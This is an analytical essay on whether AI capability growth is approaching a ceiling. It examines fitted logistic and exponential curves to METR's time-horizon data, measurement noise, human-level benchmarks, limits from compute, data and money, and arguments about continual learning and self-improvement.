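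A clearer case may eventually come from a current prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. That would put the limit close to what machines can already do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in July 2026 that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. An AI system had come third in Metaculus's spring tournament, and people on the site gave AI a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer tournament and a 95 per cent chance of winning one before 2030.

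Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. Cowen's prediction now looks closer. But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters have warned that an early win for AI on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, would partly reflect the test's design. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome.

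Kapoor and Narayanan base their limit on the argument that chance plays such a large part in these events that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could. If they are right, machines should improve until they match the best people and then stop. Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, has found no decisive answer to the argument and expects the results to settle it within two years. That will require agreement on what counts as "meaningfully" better forecasting, since even a small advantage can make a lot of money in a betting market.

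## Can a fitted curve show that progress is levelling off now?

Someone who thinks AI is close to its limit might look for proof in the measurements instead of asking forecasters. The usual method is to fit a logistic curve to past results and see where its ceiling and inflection point fall. In the invented test-score example, curves with ceilings of 80 and 1,000 both passed close to the same three scores, so the scores couldn't show which ceiling was right. Researchers had the same problem in 2026, when they drew opposite conclusions from largely the same data on AI models.

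### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Let K be the ceiling of a logistic curve, h the present level, and r the rate at which h would grow if there were no ceiling. The growth rate at level h is

r · (1 − h/K)

At h = 10, a ceiling of 1,000 lowers the growth rate by 1 per cent and a ceiling of 10,000 lowers it by 0.1 per cent. If the level would otherwise double every four months, the lower ceiling adds about a day to the doubling time and the higher one adds about three hours. A forecaster has to detect that difference to tell which ceiling is right.

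Ordinary measurement error hides a 1 per cent reduction in the growth rate. Suppose the true rate is three doublings a year, a laboratory releases five models at three-month intervals, and each measurement has a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of two of the true value. If the errors are independent, a straight line fitted to the logarithms gives a growth rate with a standard error of about 0.6 doublings a year. That is about 20 per cent of the true rate, far larger than the reduction.

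Even at its inflection point, an S-curve is only a factor of two below an exponential curve that started from the same place, and a single measurement can be off by that much. With a ceiling of 1,000, an S-curve that starts at 10 reaches its inflection point at 500 a little over two years later, when the exponential would be at about 990. By then the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its original value, so a run of measurements would show the change, but a measurement of one new model would not.

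In another invented example, someone estimates the ceiling anyway for a machine that scored 40 two years ago and 80 last year. Exactly one logistic curve passes through those two scores and this year's.

| This year's score | Ceiling | Inflection point | Next year's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 213 | Half a year ago | 171 |
| 150 | 640 | In a year and a half | 254 |
| 155 | 1,280 | In two years and nine months | 284 |
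| 160 | None | Never | 320 |

Lowering the score from 160 to 155, a drop of only 3 per cent, gives the fitted curve a ceiling it did not have before. At 130, which is 19 per cent below 160, the fitted curve has already passed its inflection point. If the measurements can be wrong by 20 per cent, all four rows are compatible with the same true growth.

### Raw hours and logarithms

Forecasters usually choose the curve with the smallest total squared error, and the result depends on whether they measure error in hours or as a percentage. GPT-4 could do software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three years later, could do tasks of about 12 hours. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for GPT-4, twice the measured value, and misses Opus 4.6 by 10 per cent. In hours, the errors are 0.067 and 1.2, and their squares are 0.0044 and 1.44, so the 10 per cent miss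 on Opus 4.6 counts more than 300 times as much as the twofold miss on GPT-4.

Using logarithms reverses the weights. A twofold miss is an error of one doubling, and a 10 per cent miss is an error of 0.14 doublings, so the twofold miss on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much when the errors are squared.

Errors in these data are roughly proportional to the measured value, often a factor of two in either direction. A fit to raw hours suits data whose errors are all about the same size in hours. Here it gives the most weight to the newest models, whose values are the least certain in hours. If the last two or three come out low by chance, the fitted curve will bend, even if the earlier models follow an exponential closely.

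### METR's trend

The measurements in dispute are METR's *50% time horizons*, which work like the 80% horizon described earlier but require a model to succeed only half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. For each model, METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

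1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR then draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, which amounts to fitting an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and thought growth might have accelerated in 2024.

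The formula for a single model also describes a logistic curve, but that curve compares short tasks with long ones at one moment, so it is unrelated to any ceiling on progress over time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend. METR has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", as in the table above. The second reason is sound. The first doesn't support METR's claim that a logistic curve is a poor fit, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits exponential data as well as an exponential does. METR's data can show that a ceiling isn't needed to explain past growth, but not that no ceiling exists.

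### The logistic curve of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the logistic curve that METR had declined to fit. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and minimised the squared error in the raw horizons. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They concluded that AI might plateau soon.

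They also built a model with two parts. One part is the ability of the basic language model, and the other is the ability that developers add by training it to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The parts multiply:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each part follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base part reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that the reasoning part would reach its own on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points rises steeply until the last inflection point and then levels off. On this account, the steady exponential growth that METR reported came from one technology taking over as another slowed.

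To compare the curves, they measured how far each one missed the 15 horizons used to fit it.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Raw horizons | 27.37 |
| Two parts, both logistic | Results on individual tasks | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | Results on individual tasks | 511.80 |
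| Two parts, both exponential | Results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic has an error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that these figures are "not directly comparable" because they fitted the logistic to minimise exactly this error, while METR fitted its curve to minimise a different one. They also call the comparison between their two-part model and METR's curve "not rigorous", because their model has more parameters and can fit the data more closely. All the errors are in-sample, so they do not measure how well the curves predict AI models that were not used to fit them.

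The last row of the table supports their caution. A two-part exponential model can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if its reasoning part is close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve, so the difference must come from the fitting method.

The errors must be in minutes, because GPT-5, one of the newest models in the set, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that matched 14 models perfectly and missed the fifteenth by 71 minutes would have a mean squared error of about 340, the same as METR's exponential. No plausible miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was only seconds long, could have visibly changed the mean squared error.

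Ge and colleagues wrote that their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They did not claim to have found the true curve, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. They showed that fitting the same data differently produces a different forecast. But in their abstract they also assert that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, which they cannot establish with a comparison they themselves consider unfair.

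The levelling off is also built into the two-part model, which includes only two existing technologies and so must level off once the second one slows. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. A similar model fitted in early 2024, before o1, would have had only the base part and missed everything that reasoning added.

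### What later models did

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the single logistic implies a ceiling of about twice the leading horizon in June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August. The implied ceiling is therefore roughly four hours.

According to its update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint. Cotra puts that model's horizon at about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

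Part of the increase came from a change of tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set, on which GPT-5's horizon is about three hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. Raising the fitted ceiling in the same proportion gives a little over five hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 alone therefore did not quite rule out that ceiling, but Mythos Preview made it very hard to defend.

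METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eight times the adjusted ceiling.

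The two-part model is harder to test, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. After the model's inflection in June 2026, each part could less than double, so the projected horizon could rise less than fourfold. If GPT-5's three-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about eight hours that June, so the ceiling could be at most around 32 hours. A horizon of one working week would exceed that, but not by enough to rule out the model, given the measurement errors.

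### How large are the errors?

David Rein of METR wrote of its recent results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March 2026 METR published the statistician Alexander Barry's analysis of how much the results depended on METR's own choices. METR had just found and corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

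Barry found that several other reasonable choices also reduced them. Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose details were public. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 did especially well on. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happens because METR's formula can fit occasional failures on easy tasks only by making success decline slowly as tasks get longer. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

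The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 per cent of those estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose listed lengths are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone.

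These corrections affect the shape of the curve because they change the results for the newest models most. The correction for uncertain task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so applying it would make recent growth look slower. But if horizons double every four months, the fall from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is only about five months of progress. The errors would have to be much larger to turn the trend into a plateau.

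Results at the top of the range depend on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post of December 2025, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for leading models that year. Their topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the exponential also rested on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defence of the past trend, but a recent bend would show up only in the latest few models.

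METR (2026) reports that its larger set of 228 tasks includes 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. Still, none was longer than 30 hours, and Barry has said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace workers. These problems would be serious for anyone who took a 12-hour horizon to mean that AI can do any 12-hour job, but they matter less for the doubling time. If everyone METR timed was slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. The bias would distort the doubling time only if the factor differed between short and long tasks.

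Time horizons vary enormously with the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The software trend would not show a ceiling in one of these other fields, and a ceiling in software need not apply elsewhere.

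### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried to avoid some of the problems of fitting a curve to finished estimates. He used a Bayesian version of *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, with METR's tasks as the questions and AI models as the students. Unlike METR's formula, his model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

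Moss then assumed four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line makes the time horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic curve makes it grow faster than that, a power law allows either faster or slower growth, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching two future horizons.

| Shape of growth in ability | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
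|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages with wide ranges around them. Using the straight line, Moss gave a 95 per cent probability that models would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. He thought even these ranges were too narrow, because he had treated the human task times as exact.

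The usual tests of fit could not distinguish between the four shapes. They measured how well each shape predicted results left out of the fit, but those results came from the same period as the rest, so a shape could do well and still fail to predict the following year's results. A hindcast, which fits each shape to results from before a cut-off date and tests it on later ones, would be more informative, but the record is short and would leave few models on each side of that date.

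METR's Thomas Kwa replied that Moss had used only the newer set of measurements, and that the earlier ones, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favour a straight line or a power law slightly faster than exponential. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed his starting assumptions about that date, so they were no more useful for predicting runaway growth than for predicting a plateau.

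From the straight line alone, he estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's. Researchers can therefore agree about the recent rate of growth even if they disagree about the future.

They disagree much more about the 80% horizon. METR's figure for a model that was probably Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. Moss got 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length and about five minutes for a task chosen at random. The second figure is lower because a few very hard tasks reduce the average success rate. Barry used a method like Moss's second one but calculated the uncertainty in human times differently, and his results were about twice METR's. Moss found that this choice moved most of his forecasts by a year or two, much less than the choice of curve did.

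### Does every doubling mean the same?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian questioned the scale itself. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The assumption was nearly right for most task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

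Their estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the 60 per cent expected from METR's formula. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks.

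They say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted a rescaled abstract measure of ability, it nearly matched METR's time horizons, so the unusual stretch between 2 and 30 minutes has not distorted the overall trend much.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern found so far will hold for longer tasks that nobody has yet tested. Suppose AI ability rises at a constant rate, but tasks that take 40 to 80 hours turn out to be much harder for AI than shorter ones. The time horizon would grow more slowly as models entered that range, and a logistic curve would fit well, even though the models were improving as fast as before. If those tasks were only slightly harder, the horizon would jump and progress would seem to accelerate. A bend in METR's graph could therefore reflect the tasks, so researchers would have to check how hard the new tasks are before treating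 the bend as a limit.

### The exponential needs an explanation too

The weakness of one fitted ceiling does not justify extending the exponential. Ge and colleagues observe that anyone who extends it is implicitly predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace those whose gains are slowing. Such breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but the curve does not show why. A forecaster with no better information can fall back on Lindy's law.

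METR's original exponential also predicted poorly, because growth was faster than it implied. If o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 had doubled every seven months, the leading horizon would have been about 12 hours in November 2026. The reported figure is a working week. Doubling every four months would have given a much closer figure of about 49 hours, but a forecaster would have needed to know in advance that the faster rate would persist. Cotra faced this uncertainty when she forecast the leading horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because growth might have accelerated. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

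A causal account would at least include a reason for the growth rate to change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, attributed the recent speed of progress partly to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

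Results on METR's tasks also do not establish what is happening in ordinary work. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

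The same company's figures show rapid improvement over a longer period. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Their October rate on these longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time had more than doubled in seven months. The level was far below METR's, since they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI measured its own agents and the mix of tasks may have changed.

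Anthropic's internal test results point to acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR examined results for all of the company's models, including three it had not released. The trend line through those results became about twice as steep in October 2025, four months after the slowdown was supposed to start according to the single logistic curve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the increase on Anthropic's own index at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7.

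METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. It estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. METR found no major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that might stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in the result.

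## What would make today's level or the human level a real limit?

Fitted curves have not shown where AI progress will stop, but identifying an obstacle could. In 2001, engineers had good reason to say that heat and leaking current would stop processor clock speeds from rising as before, and by 2005 the rise had almost stopped. People have proposed similar obstacles that would hold AI near human skill or near its present level. Others think AI has begun to speed up its own development, which would make the present special as the start of faster progress. Any of these claims could be correct without involving presence bias if the mechanism it depends on exists and is strong enough.

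### Does learning from people set a ceiling?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text people have written. A model that perfectly imitated average chess players would play average chess. If it chose a better move than the one a player made, training would penalize it for not matching the record. So a system that learns only by imitation should arguably stall near the skill of the people it learned from.

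One weakness of this argument is that a model imitates many people at once. In August 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with several levels of human expertise in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. On a test of chemistry knowledge, specialists scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. On a similar biology test, the scores were 60.5 and 87.5 per cent. A model trained on text about every speciality can hold more knowledge than any one specialist, even if people wrote all of that text. But the lab thinks these results reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, so they don't show that imitation leads to superhuman skill.

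In self-play, a program learns without human examples by playing against itself. Training makes the moves that led to wins more likely, and the opponent improves along with the program. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes a version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player five months earlier. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 points on the rating scale that chess players use.

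Developers train language models in a similar way, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A working program gets the same reward whether or not any person could have written it. The model still needs problems it can sometimes solve, because it learns very little when every attempt fails.

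Many tasks have no such check. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that this kind of training would not generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. He expected language models to become reliable tools for fixed tasks and to fail outside them. He added that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might no longer hold. A few months later, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad, which is compatible with his main claim because olympiad problems are fairly easy to check.

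Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but noted that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments also supports Ruthenis's view. He was less successful in doubting that AI agents would get much better at long tasks, because the leading time horizon in METR's tests has since grown from under two hours to about a working week. However, he discounted those tests because their tasks are tidier than real work.

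Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that progress will probably not stop at the level of the most capable people. It cites superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, the close relationship between computing power and ability, and the prospect of more computing power. The games are good evidence that human skill is not a general barrier, but each has a rule that determines who won, so they may be weaker evidence about tasks without a clear measure of success.

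### What happened when machines reached human skill

If the human level were a natural stopping point, progress should have slowed as machines approached the skill of the best people. AI Impacts (2020) studied how long machines took to go from beginner to champion level at several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
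| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 | Weakly solved in 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Much stronger within months |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower gains until at least 2020 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates programs passing the best human players to 2006 rather than to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, because winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. The paper uses Elo ratings, which depend on a player's results and the strength of their opponents. A program rated about 800, roughly a beginner's level, existed in 1957. In 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, above any human rating before or since, and by July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558.

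Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while they crossed the human range and about 47 a year afterwards, with no sign of a pause at the world champion's level. The small difference between the two rates means little, because the early ratings are unreliable and programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

Draughts had a real ceiling not far above the best human player. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill, which made Chinook champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that researchers weakly solved the game in 2007, meaning they found a way to guarantee at least a draw from the starting position. No program can beat an opponent who plays perfectly, so a program could improve little on a player as good as Tinsley, except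 by beating weaker opponents more reliably. This limit came from the rules of draughts, so it does not apply to other tasks.

Of the four, image recognition is the most relevant to the argument about human data, because the programs learned from labels people had given to pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a contest in which programs had five guesses at what each picture showed. The best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 15.3 per cent in 2012, already below the median of about 19 per cent for untrained people. In 2015 a program reached 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for the better of two trained people.

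That person had labelled only 1,500 pictures, so the human figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the gap. The program may not have been better in 2015, but later programs kept improving, though more slowly. We would expect progress to slow if mistakes in the human labels limited the score, but we would also expect it to slow on any test as errors approach zero.

In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, machines took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. The time to cross the human range varies from a few years to half a century, and machines did not get stuck at champion level in any of these cases. But chess programs got most of their strength from search, so there was no reason for human ability to limit them. All the tasks also have clear scores, which is partly why such long records exist.

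Newer comparisons cover a wider range of skills. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses technical and scientific test results to place people and AI models on one scale. By its estimate, the leading models passed average people in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025. It projects that they will match top performers, such as olympiad medallists, around October 2027.

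These dates come from a straight line fitted to the models' scores, so their even spacing cannot show whether progress slowed at any human level. There are also few human scores. The level for top performers is based on only two, from a leading player of a geography game and a three-time olympiad gold medallist.

The lab's August 2026 study separates four kinds of skill and finds less even results. Models had passed every human level in scientific knowledge and were reaching the level of educated non-specialists on long practical tasks, such as software projects. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The lab saw no sign of slowing and projected that models would match specialists on the puzzles by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. But only 6 per cent of the possible test results were available, and in four of the ten runs of the lab's statistical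 model, the best AI ranked below the average person on puzzles.

These projections make it possible to test the human-ceiling argument by the end of 2028. If models still perform between specialists and top performers then, even though developers have kept adding computing power and the tests leave room for higher scores, that would be good evidence for a ceiling. If by then models clearly outperform the best people at work that no computer can check, as judged by experts who do not know who produced it, the argument will have failed.

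### Power, chips, data and money

Developers have increased the computing power used to train the largest models by four to five times a year since 2010, and this growth cannot continue indefinitely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip supplies would allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. At the historical rate, developers would reach that size in 2028 or 2029, so these limits could begin to slow this growth around the end of the decade.

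The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, more slowly than the largest training runs, according to estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The share of the world's AI computing power that the largest run needs therefore grows by 20 to 50 per cent a year. If that share were already a tenth, the largest run would need all of the world's AI computing power within about five and a half to twelve years. Growth in training runs would have to slow to the pace of chip supply well before then.

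Money sets a limit of the same kind. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. Even if spending started at only 0.1 per cent of world output, it would exceed world output in just over six years if it tripled every year. So growth at this rate must end by the early 2030s, and it will end sooner if investors lose confidence.

Data may run short first. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite arguments that a lack of high-quality data could hold models back, but also a finding that most improvements in training methods help models learn more from the same data. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers, though only in some subjects.

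A shortage of any of these inputs would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. Better methods also cut the computing power needed to reach a given level to about a third each year, on one common estimate. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows 13.5-fold. If computing power stopped growing but efficiency continued to triple, progress measured in doublings would slow to about 42 per cent of its former rate. It would probably slow further in practice, because researchers have historically relied on more computing power to find and test better methods.

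*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI might match human researchers before power and other practical constraints slow scaling. It cites a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. Eighteen months later, the best reasoning models outperformed PhD-level experts on these questions. One of those models, DeepSeek's r1, reportedly used about a quarter as much computing power in training as GPT-4.

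| Possible limit | When it could bind | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Around 2030 | Developers delay larger runs for lack of supply, and progress slows | Progress keeps its pace after runs stop growing |
| Human-written text | 2026 to 2032 | More computing power brings little gain without new text | Gains continue into the 2030s with little new text |
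| Money | By the early 2030s | Investors cut spending and progress slows | Cheaper methods keep progress going after spending levels off |

The table includes only observations about what happens to progress, because a shortage alone doesn't establish a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers outcomes for 2030 ranging from stagnation to systems that match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. Computing power will probably become scarcer around then, but that doesn't rule out either end of the range.

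### The cost of mistakes

Running a model could also become the limiting cost, particularly on long tasks. Toby Ord has suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

On a task ten times as long as h, the agent would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and someone would have to check the attempts to find the one that worked. Under this model, a somewhat longer task can cost far more to complete, even if each attempt is cheap.

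*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* describes a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task. The chance of success becomes

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

where κ is between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. With κ at 0.6, the agent would complete the task ten times as long as h about once in 16 attempts, and with κ at 0.9, about once in 250. Hamilton found that this formula may fit the data as well as Ord's. In the more favourable cases, the cost of checking the work matters more than the cost of running the agent.

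Ord also expects further gains from training models on checkable answers to become very expensive. A model may work for hours on a problem and learn only whether it succeeded, so it learns less from each unit of computing power as tasks get longer.

People can test both concerns by the end of 2027, when the newest models should have enough results on tasks several times longer than their 50% horizons. Cost is a serious obstacle if success falls as steeply as in Ord's first formula and the computing cost of each doubling of the horizon keeps rising. It is not if κ stays well below 1 and horizons keep doubling at the recent rate without such a rise. Neither formula implies a fixed ceiling, because h can grow.

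### Do current methods lack something essential?

Another proposed obstacle is the lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Developers normally fix a model's internal settings before releasing it. The model can read notes about earlier work, but doing the work does not change those settings. A new employee may need only one or two corrections to stop making a mistake. If a model needed hundreds to change its behaviour, nobody could train it on the job in the same way, however well it did on tests.

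This is a plausible reason why high test scores might not translate into doing a whole job, but it is less clear that it sets a limit. Companies release new models every few months, so they can use the lessons of one model's work to train the next. They may also have had little reason to solve the problem while making models larger brought such quick gains. Critics reply that further training cannot turn a system built to imitate text into a continual learner, and that developers would have to design it differently from the start.

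Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues more broadly that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and that predicting one word after another is a poor way to plan. In his view, a system needs a *world model*, an internal model that lets it predict the consequences of its actions before it chooses one. He is sceptical about language models but not about machine intelligence, and he has spent years working on an alternative.

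If LeCun is right, language models have the kind of limit that propellers had, and a different design could pass it. The obstacle Ruthenis sees would likewise delay general AI rather than prevent it. He expects no current approach to lead there but thinks few new insights are missing, and in 2025 he roughly guessed that it would take another 5 to 15 years.

Researchers could test the claim about continual learning by keeping the same model in an unfamiliar job for six months, with its notes and feedback, and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario for 2030 in which systems seamlessly learn new skills while in use. If language models improved on the job as quickly as people by then, continual learning would not have been a barrier. If they still did not, and companies had mostly failed to use them for whole jobs despite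 high test scores, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. LeCun's objection would lose force if a language model could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical settings by 2030.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The claim that AI is about to take off needs a mechanism too. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But Cunningham and colleagues explain that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even when machines do all the research.

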